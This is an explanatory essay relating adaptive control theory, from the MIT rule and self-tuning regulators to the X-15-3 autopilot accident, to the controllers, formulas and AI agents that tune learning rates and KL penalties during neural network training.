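# Lessons from adaptive control for AI systems that tune their own learning

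## The self-tuning loop and its parts

Adaptive control is the engineering of controllers that change their own settings while they run. It grew out of autopilots for fast aircraft in the 1950s and later reached paper mills, ships and ore crushers. Several early designs became unstable in ways nobody had predicted, and it took control theorists until the 1980s to explain most of those failures and to prove when such a system stays stable. AI developers now build similar systems. During a training run, a formula, a small controller or another AI system may change how fast the model learns, how far it can move in one update, or how much each objective counts. How much of the older theory applies to these systems depends on how well their parts match those of an adaptive controller.

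### One loop, then two

Suppose someone in a shower wants the water at 38 °C. They feel how far off it is, turn the tap, wait, and turn it again. Engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*, which here is the tap, the pipes and the boiler. The *controller*, here the bather, sets how far the tap turns each time. The *error* is the difference between the wanted and the measured temperature. The *gain* is the number that sets how strongly the controller reacts to the error, for instance half a notch of tap per degree. This is a *feedback* loop because the result of each turn becomes the next measurement.

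Suppose one notch changes the water by $b$ degrees and the bather turns $k$ notches per degree of error. A turn then moves the water by $bk$ times the error, so

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - bk)\,e.$$

At home, with $b = 2$ and $k = 0.5$, one turn removes the whole error. In a hotel where $b = 3$, each turn multiplies the error by −0.5, so the water overshoots but the error halves. Where $b = 5$, the factor is −1.5, and each turn makes the error larger. The error dies out only if $bk$ lies between 0 and 2.

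A constant gain can handle some uncertainty about the plant, but not all. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1987) gives an example in which no constant gain works because the sign of $b$ is unknown, like a tap that might turn either way. The gain must have the same sign as $b$, so the controller has to determine that sign while it is running.

That takes a second loop around the first. Åström describes an inner loop, made up of the plant and an ordinary feedback controller, and an outer loop that adjusts the controller's settings. The hotel guest is running an outer loop when they notice that nine notches brought 27 degrees instead of the expected 18 and turn more gently from then on. An *adaptive controller* has such a loop built in, and its *adaptation rate* is how fast the outer loop changes the settings. Åström distinguishes this from auto-tuning, where an operator switches the outer loop on,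 waits for good settings and switches it off again.

Philip Whitaker's group at MIT built one of the two classic versions, *model reference adaptive control*, in the late 1950s. The designer writes a *reference model* of how the aircraft should respond and feeds it the same commands as the real aircraft. The outer loop then adjusts the controller to shrink the difference between the two responses. Åström's lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2020) work through the simplest case. The plant follows $\dot y = -ay + bu$, where $y$ is its output and $u$ the control signal; the model follows $\dot y_m = -a_m y_m + b_m u_c$, where $u_c$ is the command. With the controller $u = \theta_1 u_c - \theta_2 y$, the plant behaves exactly like the model when $\theta_1 = b_m/b$ and $\theta_2 = (a_m - a)/b$. For $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $a_m = b_m = 2$, these settings are 4 and 2. A designer who knew $a$ and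 $b$ could calculate them, but the adaptive controller has to find them from the error $y - y_m$ alone.

The other classic version, the *self-tuning regulator*, explicitly estimates the plant. In 1958 Rudolf Kalman proposed estimating the coefficients of a plant model from recent data at every sampling instant, then computing the best controller for that model. He had a special-purpose computer built to do this, but Åström remarks that the regulator never worked. Åström and Björn Wittenmark published a version in 1973 that took about 35 lines of code. The design step treats the estimates as if they were exact, a shortcut called *certainty equivalence*. In the shower, a bather who believes that a notch is worth $\hat b$ degrees will choose the gain $1/\hat b$, and the error then shrinks only if $\hat b$ is more than half the true $b$. An estimate that is too high only slows the correction,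 but one below half the true value makes the water temperature swing more and more widely. Åström's account of the 1973 regulator includes a condition with the same factor of one half.

The control theorist Brian Anderson separates three time scales in such systems. The closed loop's own dynamics are the fastest, like the few seconds the water takes to respond to a turn of the tap. Identification, or learning the plant's properties, takes several turns. The plant itself changes more slowly, as when limescale builds up in the boiler over months. Designers usually want each time scale to be much longer than the one before. If the outer loop changes the gain before the last turn has taken effect, it corrects for a weak tap when the response is only delayed. If the plant changes faster than identification can follow, the settings are always out of date. *Learning Changes the World and Then What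 Was Learned has Changed* (2026) reports both faults in neural networks that keep learning inside a control loop. The network failed to track its moving target when the learning rate was too low. When the rate was too high, the separation of time scales broke down and the machinery chattered.

### The same diagram over a training run

Training a neural network is already a feedback loop. The training algorithm measures the loss, a number for how badly the model is doing, and moves the model's weights $w$ a little way downhill:

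$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, or step size, which sets how far each step goes along that gradient. The learning rate acts as the gain. It is also a *hyperparameter*, a training setting that ordinary training does not learn. Anything that changes hyperparameters during the run is an outer loop.

| Part | Shower | Adaptive autopilot | Training run |
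|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Tap, pipes, boiler | Aircraft | Model in training, with its data and loss |
| Inner controller | Bather's hand | Flight controller | Training algorithm |
| Tuned setting | Notches per degree | Controller gains | A hyperparameter |
| Error in the outer loop | Expected minus actual change in temperature | Aircraft's response minus the reference model's | A measurement of the run minus its target |
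| Tuner | Bather's judgement | Adjustment mechanism | Formula, feedback controller or AI agent |

*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) draws the boundary elsewhere, treating the training algorithm as the plant and using a feedback controller to steer it towards a good minimum. This fits a tuner's situation well, because a tuner never acts on the model directly, only on a loop that already has its own dynamics. The reference model carries over less well. Whitaker's engineers could specify the whole response they wanted from an aircraft, but most of the outer loops in the examples below have only one target number or a score to increase.

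### What the outer loop tunes

The learning rate is the simplest case. Other settings limit how far training can move the model, and two of them are called *clipping*. Gradient clipping caps the length of the gradient before the step. The other kind is part of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. PPO divides the probability of an output under the new model by its probability under the old one. Once that ratio leaves the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ in the direction the reward favours, moving it further does not improve the objective.

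The *KL penalty* works over the whole run. It charges the model for moving its outputs away from those of a fixed reference version, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the modified reward for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

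where $r$ is the original reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\rho$ the reference. Averaged over the model's outputs, the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The weight $\beta$ matters a great deal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the best possible model under this objective, and in it $\log(\pi/\rho)$ equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant. So if one answer earns a reward one point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ over the reference. That is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

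*Goal weights* set how much each objective counts. In *Pixelis*, Zhou (2026) trained a model that inspects images with software tools. Its reward was a weighted sum of four terms: a correct final answer, curiosity, coherence between neighbouring steps, and a deduction for invalid or overlong chains of actions. $\beta$ is also a weight in a sum, but the KL term it scales keeps the model near a known starting point, whereas the goal weights define what the model should become.

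### Three kinds of tuner

The oldest and still the most common way to adjust training settings is a fixed formula. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical schedule for a language model, with 100 steps of warm-up, a long period at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, and then a decay to $5\times10^{-6}$. Limits can also follow a schedule, and *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) widened PPO's clip range from 0.15 to 0.3 during training. These schedules depend on the step count and take no measurement from the run, so strictly speaking they are not adaptive control. They cannot cause an oscillation by reacting to their own effects, but they also cannot respond when something goes wrong, which Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticize in *LLMZero*. Other formulas close the loop by using measurements from the run. Hypergradient descent, for example, adjusts the learning rate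 by gradient descent while the model itself trains by gradient descent.

With a feedback controller the outer loop has an explicit target. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let $\beta$ vary:

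$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

If the target is 8 and the measured divergence is 12, the relative error is 0.5. The clip reduces it to 0.2, and $\beta$ goes up by 2%. The clip limits the adaptation rate to 2% per update, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates.

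This controller is *proportional*, meaning that it responds only to the present error. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds an *integral* term, which responds to the sum of past errors. Its controller is designed to hold a language model's entropy, the spread of its choices over possible next words, at a chosen level by changing the relative weight of successful and unsuccessful samples in the loss. The paper's analysis shows that proportional control is enough to bring the entropy to its target when the training samples come from the current model, but samples from an older version cause a permanent offset that only the integral term removes. Zhou used a controller with a third, derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, to hold the average KL divergence per token near 0.15. The four goal weights in the same project were tuned on a development set and then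 kept fixed, so one system can contain both an adaptive setting and one that is only auto-tuned.

The newest tuner is an AI agent. Fang and colleagues, at Amazon, gave language-model agents the training curves of a smaller model and let them propose new settings for the next phase, several at a time. In a chemistry task, the agent saw the KL loss jump sixteenfold while answers grew longer and validation scores stayed flat, so it raised the KL penalty to five times its old value. Ziegler's controller would have needed at least 82 updates to raise the penalty that much. But the agent acts much less often, with hours of computing between decisions. It can also return to an earlier saved copy of the model and try again, which an autopilot cannot do. This is an advantage for AI training when the damage is confined to the training run.

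### Stable, converged, safe

People use the terms *stability*, *convergence* and *safety* loosely, which causes trouble with self-tuning systems. Stability means that small disturbances stay small or die out. For a tuner, convergence means that the settings reach their right values. Safety means that the system never enters a forbidden state.

The hotel shower can have stability without convergence or safety if $b = 3$ and the bather still believes that a notch is worth 2 degrees. The water starts at 20 °C, and anything above 45 °C scalds. The first error is 18 degrees, so the bather turns nine notches, and the water jumps to 47 °C and scalds them. The temperature then goes to 33.5, 40.25 and about 36.9, and eventually settles at 38. If the outer loop is slow, the bather's estimate will have barely moved from 2 by then, and with no error left, nothing will correct it. A bather who updated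 faster would divide the 27-degree rise by nine notches and get the right figure after the first turn, but would already have been scalded.

A system can also be safe without being stable. If the same bather is in a house where $b = 5$, and a stop keeps the tap from turning past 45 °C, the water swings between 27.5 and 45 °C for as long as the bather stands there, but it never burns them.

A model reference controller can also behave well with the wrong settings. In Åström's example the right values were 4 and 2, but with a constant command, settings of 3 and 1 bring the plant to the same resting point with no error there. The difference shows only when the command varies more, because the plant then responds too slowly with those settings. Likewise, a KL controller can hold its target to the second decimal while the model learns something harmful within the permitted distance, and nothing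 in the loop reacts because the controller's error is zero.

### From the 1950s to the 2000s

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, divide the field's history into a first burst of invention, a period of work on stability from about 1965, and a later one on robustness. The main dates are these:

- **1957–59.** Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Whitaker's group introduced the MIT rule for making the adjustment. MIT, Honeywell and General Electric all appear in the *Proceedings Of The Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium* of 1959.
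- **1960.** Alexander Feldbaum argued that a controller of an uncertain plant must both probe it and act with caution, and that the two aims conflict.
- **1965–66.** With evidence mounting that the MIT rule could go unstable, Butchart and Shackcloth, and then Parks, redesigned the adjustment around Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that never increase.
- **1967.** An X-15 rocket plane with Honeywell's adaptive autopilot crashed on 15 November, an accident that Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, took up again four decades later.
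- **1973.** The self-tuning regulator appeared in print and went on trial at a Swedish paper mill. In the same year a computer in Lund ran an ore crusher 1,400 km away in Kiruna, and production rose by 15%.
- **1979–80.** Egardt, Morse, Narendra, and Goodwin with Ramadge and Caines published general stability proofs.
- **1982.** Charles Rohrs and colleagues published a counterexample in which controllers of the kind the proofs covered went unstable. During the same decade engineers also studied *bursting*, sudden oscillation in adaptive systems that had long run quietly.
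- **1980s and 1990s.** Theorists modified the adjustment rules to withstand disturbances and unmodelled dynamics, the behaviour of a real plant that its model leaves out. Industrial products had reached the market by 1982.
- **2006.** Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao introduced L1 adaptive control, which others later flew on several aircraft.

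## How fast a system can tune itself

Designers want the loop that tunes a controller to run slower than the controller itself. For the MIT rule, developed by Whitaker's group, a few lines of algebra show that how much slower depends on the size of the commands, so a tuner that is stable with small commands can be unstable with large ones. Hypergradient descent, which tunes a learning rate much as the MIT rule tuned an autopilot, has the same weakness.

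### The MIT rule

Suppose a designer knows the shape of an aircraft's response but not its strength. The plant is then $k_pZ(s)$, where $k_p$ is an unknown positive number and $Z(s)$, the *transfer function*, describes how the output lags behind the input. The symbol $s$ stands for the rate of change, so $y = u/(s+1)$ is shorthand for $\dot y + y = u$. The reference model is $k_mZ(s)$. The controller has one setting, $\theta$, which multiplies the command $r$ on its way to the plant. As long as $\theta$ stays constant, the error is

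$$e = y - y_m = (k_p\theta - k_m)\,Z(s)\,r,$$

and it vanishes when $\theta = k_m/k_p$.

The MIT rule is gradient descent on the squared error $e^2/2$. It moves $\theta$ against the derivative of that quantity, which is $e$ times $\partial e/\partial\theta$. From the formula above, $\partial e/\partial\theta = k_pZ(s)r$, and this equals $y_m$ times $k_p/k_m$. The designer does not know $k_p$, but it is only a positive constant, so it can disappear into the adaptation rate $g$:

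$$\dot\theta = -g\,e\,y_m.$$

If the aircraft responds more strongly than the model while the model's output is positive, $\theta$ goes down.

This derivation cheats slightly. It treats $\theta$ as constant in order to work out how to change it, while the real output at any moment still reflects older values of $\theta$. To find out when that matters, hold the command at a constant $R$ and choose units in which $Z(0)=1$, so that the model settles at $k_mR$. The rule becomes

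$$s\theta = -g\,k_mR\,\big(k_pR\,Z(s)\,\theta - k_mR\big).$$

With all the terms in $\theta$ on one side, the loop's own motions are those for which

$$s + g\,k_mk_pR^2\,Z(s) = 0.$$

The loop is stable if every root $s$ of this equation has a negative real part. For a plant with $Z(s) = 1/(s^2+as+b)$ the equation is $s^3 + as^2 + bs + g\,k_mk_pR^2 = 0$, and the Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on the coefficients of a polynomial, gives the condition

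$$g\,k_mk_pR^2 < ab.$$

(The choice of units makes $b=1$. For other values of $b$ the model settles at $k_mR/b$, which divides the left side by $b$.)

Suppose $a=b=k_m=k_p=1$ and $g=0.5$. With $R=1$, the left side is 0.5, and a disturbance dies out in swings that are each about 28% as large as the one before. With $R=2$, it is 2.0, and the swings grow by a factor of about 2.5 every five seconds. Only the command has changed. Doubling it makes the tuner four times as fast, because $R$ scales both the plant's output and the $y_m$ by which the rule multiplies the error. The tuner's time constant falls from two seconds to half a second, while the plant still needs about two seconds to settle. Lowering $g$ to 0.1 would raise the largest safe command from 1.4 to 3.2, but a pilot might exceed that too.

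### When slow is safe

For a small enough $g$, there is a simple argument for stability, called *averaging*. If $\theta$ barely moves while the plant responds, one can freeze it, work out the average of $e\,y_m$ over a cycle of the command, and let $\theta$ drift along that average. For a command $R\sin\omega t$, and a model whose shape $Z_m$ may differ from the plant's $Z$, this gives

$$\dot\theta \approx -\frac{g\,k_mR^2}{2}\Big(k_p|Z||Z_m|\cos\varphi\;\theta - k_m|Z_m|^2\Big),$$

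where $\varphi$ is the angle by which the plant's output lags the model's at that frequency. If the model has the right shape, $\varphi$ is zero and $\theta$ drifts to $k_m/k_p$. A moderate lag only shifts the resting point. But if $\varphi$ exceeds 90°, the cosine is negative and $\theta$ runs away from its resting point, however small $g$ is. A lower adaptation rate then only delays the failure.

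Small lags missing from the model can make the rule turn the setting the wrong way. Suppose the model is $1/(s+1)$ and the designer left out two further lags in the real aircraft, of a tenth of a second each, say in an actuator and a sensor. At 1 radian per second they add a phase lag of 11°, which does no harm. The added phase lag is 90° at 10 radians per second and 127° at 20. With a lag of 127°, the aircraft's output is mostly falling while the model's is rising, which reverses the rule's adjustments. No choice of $g$ fixes this, so the designer has to keep fast commands out of the tuner or find a better model.

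Averaging also requires the inner loop to be stable when $\theta$ is held constant. That is automatic in this example because $\theta$ sits in front of the plant, outside any feedback, so no constant value of it can make the aircraft oscillate. The condition can fail for a learning rate, which sits inside the training loop, because gradient descent diverges when the rate is too high.

### The same rule in a training run

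Write $f$ for the loss, $x$ for the weights and $\alpha$ for a learning rate that may change during the run. The last step was $x_t = x_{t-1} - \alpha\nabla f(x_{t-1})$. By the chain rule, the loss it led to changes with $\alpha$ at the rate $-\nabla f(x_t)\cdot\nabla f(x_{t-1})$. Hypergradient descent moves $\alpha$ against this derivative:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1} + \beta\,\nabla f(x_t)\cdot\nabla f(x_{t-1}).$$

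Here $\beta$ is the adaptation rate. The method raises $\alpha$ when two successive gradients point the same way, because the last step was too short, and lowers it when they point in opposite directions, because the step overshot. Luís Almeida and colleagues proposed the method in the late 1990s, and Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues rediscovered and named it in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017). Their derivation assumes that the best learning rate hardly changes between steps, much as the MIT rule's derivation treats $\theta$ as constant.

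The simplest possible loss, $f(x)=x^2/2$, is enough to break it. Its gradient is $x$, so the tuner adds $\beta$ times the product of the new and old $x$. With $\beta=0.03$ and $\alpha$ starting at 0, two starting points give these runs:

| Step | $x$ from 1 | $\alpha$ after update | $x$ from 10 | $\alpha$ after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.059 | −20 | −3 |
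| 3 | 0.913 | 0.086 | −80 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.834 | 0.109 | 3,520 | −8,403 |

With $\beta=0.03$, training converges from a starting point of 1, and from starting points up to 8, but not from 9. From 10, the first update pushes the learning rate past 2, the limit for this loss. The next correction overshoots so far that the learning rate turns negative, and training then increases the loss. Starting from 10 with $\beta=0.03$ is equivalent to starting from 1 with $\beta=3$, because the starting distance enters squared, as the command $R$ does in the MIT rule.

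Even the successful run doesn't reach the best learning rate, which is 1. The weights converge, but the learning rate rises slowly to about 0.18 and stays there, because the signal that drives the tuner shrinks as $x$ does.

In real training, the size of the gradient depends on arbitrary choices. If a programmer sums the loss over a batch of 128 examples instead of averaging it, every gradient becomes 128 times larger and the tuner's signal 16,384 times larger. The settings Baydin and colleagues chose show how sensitive the method is. They used $\beta=0.001$ with plain stochastic gradient descent, but $10^{-7}$ or $10^{-8}$ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. With those values, the method worked well on small image classifiers. Under plain gradient descent on handwritten digits, the learning rate climbed from 0.001 to about 0.05, then fell back, and the loss ended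 lower than at the fixed rate.

Dividing the signal by the squared gradient takes the starting distance out:

$$\alpha_{t} = \alpha_{t-1} + \beta\,\frac{\nabla f(x_{t})\cdot\nabla f(x_{t-1})}{\|\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|^2}.$$

On $x^2/2$ the fraction is $1-\alpha_{t-1}$, whatever $x$ is, so the gap between $\alpha$ and its best value shrinks by 3% per step from any starting point. After 50 steps, $x$ is below $10^{-16}$ of its initial size. The same method works for the MIT rule. Dividing its right-hand side by $y_m^2$ plus a small constant ensures that the quantity that must stay below $ab$ never exceeds $g\,k_p/k_m$, which is 0.5 in the example for every command.

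Normalisation does not remove the dependence on curvature, though. If the loss is $cx^2/2$, the gap between $\alpha$ and its best value $1/c$ changes by a factor of $1-\beta c$ per step. For $c=100$ and $\beta=0.03$ that factor is −2, and the run diverges from every starting point except the minimum. Baydin and colleagues describe a rule that also avoids this dependence. It multiplies $\alpha$ by one plus $\beta$ times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In one example they set $\beta$ to 0.02, so $\alpha$ can change by at most 2% per step, the same cap as in Ziegler's KL controller. At that pace, raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1 takes about 350 steps.

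### A loss of 10³⁰

For about 25 years, hypergradient descent had little theory behind it. Baydin and colleagues proved convergence only for a version that gradually replaces the tuned learning rate with a fixed one below a known safe limit. Åström would have called this auto-tuning, because it in effect switches the tuner off. *Gradient Methods with Online Scaling* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2025) gave the first guarantee for smooth convex problems. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (Chu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) then strengthened that guarantee and used it to explain why the method so often seems to fail.

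On a small quadratic test problem, they found that the normalised rule could drive the loss up to $10^{30}$ in the early steps before it fell quickly. They remark that an experienced user would have given up long before the loss came down. In control terms, such a run converges but is hardly safe. In 16-bit floating point, where the largest number is 65,504, the loss would overflow and the run would not finish.

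Their explanation treats the tuner as a player in a repeated game. At each step it picks a learning rate and receives a score, the change in loss divided by the squared gradient:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \frac{f(x-\alpha\nabla f(x)) - f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

The normalised rule is gradient descent on this score. *Regret* is the total by which the tuner's scores fall short of those of the best single learning rate in hindsight. When $f$ is convex, so is $h_x$, and a standard result then limits the regret after $K$ steps to $\rho_K = D(LD+1)\sqrt K$. Here $L$ is the largest curvature anywhere on the loss and $D$ the width of the permitted range of learning rates. The theorem bounds the remaining gap to the minimum by

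$$f(x_{K+1}) - f^\star \le \frac{\Delta^2}{K\gamma - \rho_K}$$

once $K\gamma$ exceeds $\rho_K$, where $\Delta$ measures how far from the minimum the run can be and $\gamma$ is the average progress per step at the best fixed rate. Progress grows like $K$ and regret only like $\sqrt K$, so progress wins eventually.

In the worst case, $\gamma$ is $1/(2L)$ and the bound becomes informative only after $4(LD)^2(LD+1)^2$ steps. That is 16 steps if the permitted rates span a width of $1/L$, and 48,400 if they span $10/L$. A wider range gives the tuner a chance of finding a much better rate, but it also lengthens the period in which the bound guarantees almost nothing.

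Chu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, the *null step*, skips any weight update that would raise the loss, while the tuner still learns from the failed attempt. This requires one extra evaluation of the loss per step and flattens the spike, but the tuner takes just as long to find a good rate. The second remedy shortens that wait by replacing the tuner's plain gradient descent with AdaGrad, which scales its steps using past gradients. With both remedies and momentum, the method solved 32 of 33 support-vector problems and 21 of 33 logistic regressions within 1,000 gradient evaluations, compared with 26 and 11 for Adam. All the problems were convex, and the gradients were exact.

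A null step does not fix a bad tuner. If we add one to the unnormalised run that started at 10, $x$ stays at 10 forever while the learning rate swings through 3, −3, 9 and −15, so the loss never rises but the system learns nothing.

One might conclude that the spike is a start-up problem. A second paper by the same group makes that hard to maintain. Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Methods with Online Scaling Part II. Practical Aspects*, analysed a loss with one shallow and one steep direction,

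$$f(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12x_1^2 + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}x_2^2,$$

with $\kappa$ much larger than 1. Any learning rate above $2/\kappa$ makes the steep direction diverge. When $x_2$ happens to be tiny, however, the gradient contains almost nothing about it, and the tuner raises the rate towards 1 to speed up $x_1$. If $\kappa$ is 100 and the rate has reached 0.5, $x_2$ grows 49-fold at every step, more than five-millionfold in four. By the time it is large enough to affect the tuner, the rate is far too high and takes many steps to come down. After that $x_2$ collapses faster than $x_1$, and the whole cycle starts again. By choosing the starting point, one can place a spike as late in the run as one likes, which rules out any ordinary convergence rate without the null step.

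The missing premise of the averaging argument matters here. A slower tuner was safer in the MIT example, but here slowing the tuner by reducing $\beta$ makes the spike higher. The spike's height grows at least like $\kappa^{1/(\beta\kappa)}$, because a slower tuner spends longer at learning rates that are unstable even when held fixed. The learning rate stays between $1/\kappa$ and 1 throughout, but almost all of that range is unstable for the steep direction. Limits on the learning rate therefore help only if they exclude the unstable values, and in training those values depend on the sharpness of the loss, which changes during the run.

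### Neural networks

The 2025 guarantees require a convex loss, a bound on its curvature and exact measurements. Even a network with just two weights $u$ and $v$ in series, trained on the loss $(uv-1)^2/2$, violates the first two conditions. At $u=v=0$ the loss curves up in one direction and down in another, so it is not convex. Its largest curvature is 2 at the minimum $u=v=1$ but 299 at $u=v=10$, and it increases without limit as the weights grow. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, also have kinks where the curvature is undefined.

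The regret argument fails at its first step if the score is not convex in the learning rate, as *Operator Splitting Methods with Online Scaling* (2026) points out. The problem gets worse if a tuner looks further ahead. Chen and Hazan (2023), in *Online Control for Meta-optimization*, note that the loss at the end of a run is in general a nonconvex function of the learning rate, because every step feeds into the next. A tuner that follows gradients can therefore end up at a poor setting. They recast the search for a good optimiser as a control problem and prove that, over many training runs, their controller does nearly as well as the best optimiser in a given class. But the proof covers quadratic and smooth convex losses, and for losses that change over time it assumes that the training dynamics are already stable, which they were not in the examples above.

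In *Online Learning-guided Learning Rate Adaptation via Gradient Alignment*, Jiang, Kavis and Mokhtari (2025) avoid assuming a convex loss by scoring the tuner with a function that is quadratic in the learning rate, whatever the loss looks like. Up to a small constant and a cap, the learning rate that minimises this function is the summed alignment of successive gradients divided by the summed squared gradients, each weighted by an estimate of the local curvature. The scale of the gradient cancels, and high curvature shortens the steps. They prove that a variant with normalised steps and momentum converges on nonconvex losses with noisy gradients at about the same rate as a constant learning rate, though they still assume the loss is smooth.

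Jiang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on three datasets with starting learning rates between 1 and $10^{-8}$. Their tuner made plain gradient descent largely insensitive to the starting rate. With Adam, it was stable except when the rate started at about 1. An older self-tuning rule called AdGD failed on one of the datasets, CIFAR-100, where the rate oscillated and often became far too large. AdGD has a parameter that limits how fast the rate can grow, and they had used the value its inventors recommend for the same network on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. Since that limit did not carry over between two sets of small photographs, I would not expect one tuned on a small model to work on a large one.

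Noise causes a separate problem. The null step compares two values of the loss, which requires neither convexity nor smoothness, but the values must be accurate. In ordinary training they are estimated from a small random batch of examples. In *Stochastic Gradient Methods with Online Scaling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where this noise prevents convergence. There are two training examples, both with their minimum at $x=0$. The loss of the first rises only to the right of zero, and that of the second only to the left. Start at $x=1$ with a learning rate of 2. If the batch contains the first example, the step goes to −1, where that example's loss is zero, so the step looks perfect on that example and the tuner changes nothing. If the batch contains the second example, the gradient is zero and the weight stays where it is. The weight therefore bounces between 1 and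 −1 indefinitely. In a simulation that started at $x=10$ with a learning rate of 0, the tuner reached this same oscillation within 25 updates.

Computing the step on one batch and scoring it on another fixes this. In the example, a step from 1 to −1 computed on the first batch would then sometimes be scored on the second example, whose loss has gone up, and the learning rate would fall. Zhang and colleagues prove that this version converges on strongly convex problems if the batches are large enough. When the loss values are noisy, the required batch size grows with the square of the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. A condition number of 1,000 would require batches on the order of a million examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

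In their neural-network tests, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless scored each step on the batch that had produced it, because separate batches made the tuner conservative and slow. This version has no proof, and their own counterexample applies to it. It still reached lower training and validation losses than plain gradient descent, Nesterov momentum and Adam at their fixed rates, on a small network for handwritten digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10. Baydin and colleagues used the same two benchmarks in 2017, with batches of 128. The traps seem to be rare on such problems, but the results are little guide to how the method would work on a language model whose training takes weeks and whose data change along the way. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method converges when the gradient noise does not die out.

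## Tuning up to the limit of stability

Some tuners try to keep a loop just inside its limit of stability, because the highest stable gain usually gives the closest control. Honeywell's MH-96 autopilot did this in the X-15-3, one of three rocket planes that NASA flew between 1959 and 1968, until the aircraft broke up on its 65th flight. Gradient descent on a neural network reaches a similar limit without a tuner and usually keeps working there. Some tuners that keep it away from the limit make training worse.

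### The highest gain the aircraft could bear

A B-52 released the X-15, which climbed under rocket power and then glided to a landing, usually in about twelve minutes. The X-15's tail surfaces turned it strongly in dense air but had almost no effect at the top of a high flight, where small rockets turned it instead. A control gain that suited one part of the flight was therefore wrong for another.

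The MH-96 had a reference model that turned the pilot's stick movements into a desired rate of rotation, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The difference between the desired rate $r_m$ and the actual rate $r$ went through a variable gain $K$ to the tail. If $c$ stands for the effectiveness of the tail surfaces, then in a steady manoeuvre $r = cK(r_m - r)$, and so

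$$r = \frac{cK}{1+cK}\,r_m.$$

With $cK=9$ the aircraft reaches 90% of the desired rate, and with $cK=99$ it reaches 99%. A high enough gain therefore makes almost any aircraft behave like the model. The designer doesn't need to know $c$, as long as $K$ increases when $c$ decreases.

Lags in the servos and actuators limit how high $K$ can go. Above a *critical gain* the loop oscillates, and the MH-96 autopilot used that gain as its target. Thompson and Welsh describe the mechanism in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. A filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the servo loop would start to oscillate. The autopilot compared the strength of those signals with a fixed reference, and a motor turned the gain down if they were too strong and up if they were too weak. The MIT rule can cross its limit of stability because it has no such measurement of where the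 limit is.

Pilots liked the result during re-entry. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the high gain damped out most of the aircraft's swings before it reached denser air, while the X-15s with fixed gains were often still swinging when g-forces began rising rapidly. In most other phases of flight, the pilots rated the two systems about equally. Thompson and Welsh doubted that the operational aircraft then flying with adaptive autopilots needed them.

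In practice the gain was rarely close to critical. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all put signal into the filter's band, which lowered the gain even when the loop was not close to instability. The lower gain usually didn't matter, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at the minimum.

Errors that left the gain too high were more dangerous. Large, slow commands could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation that the gain changer relied on. The gain then rose past its critical value, and the oscillation grew until the tail surfaces were moving at their maximum speed of 26° per second. At that point the oscillation sustained itself, a condition called a *limit cycle*. Slack in the mechanical linkages could also let the gain drift too high, because the loop may not oscillate until a disturbance takes up the slack.

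The engineers knew about some of this before the accident. Ground simulator tests had shown that the actuators could not keep up with large commands at high gain. On two flights, the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch control was using all the available movement of the tail, which served both axes.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second. The B-52 released the X-15-3, piloted by Major Michael Adams, at 10:30:07 at 45,000 feet. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc. The probe had never operated on a high-altitude flight. The arcing put noise into the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

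The noise drove the MH-96's gains down and slowed their recovery. This would have been harmless lower in the atmosphere, but the designers had also used the average gain to switch the reaction rockets on and off, since a high gain normally meant thin air. The rockets came on at 90% gain and went off at 60%. Because the gain was low, they stayed off for most of the flight outside the atmosphere, and no cockpit light showed that they were off.

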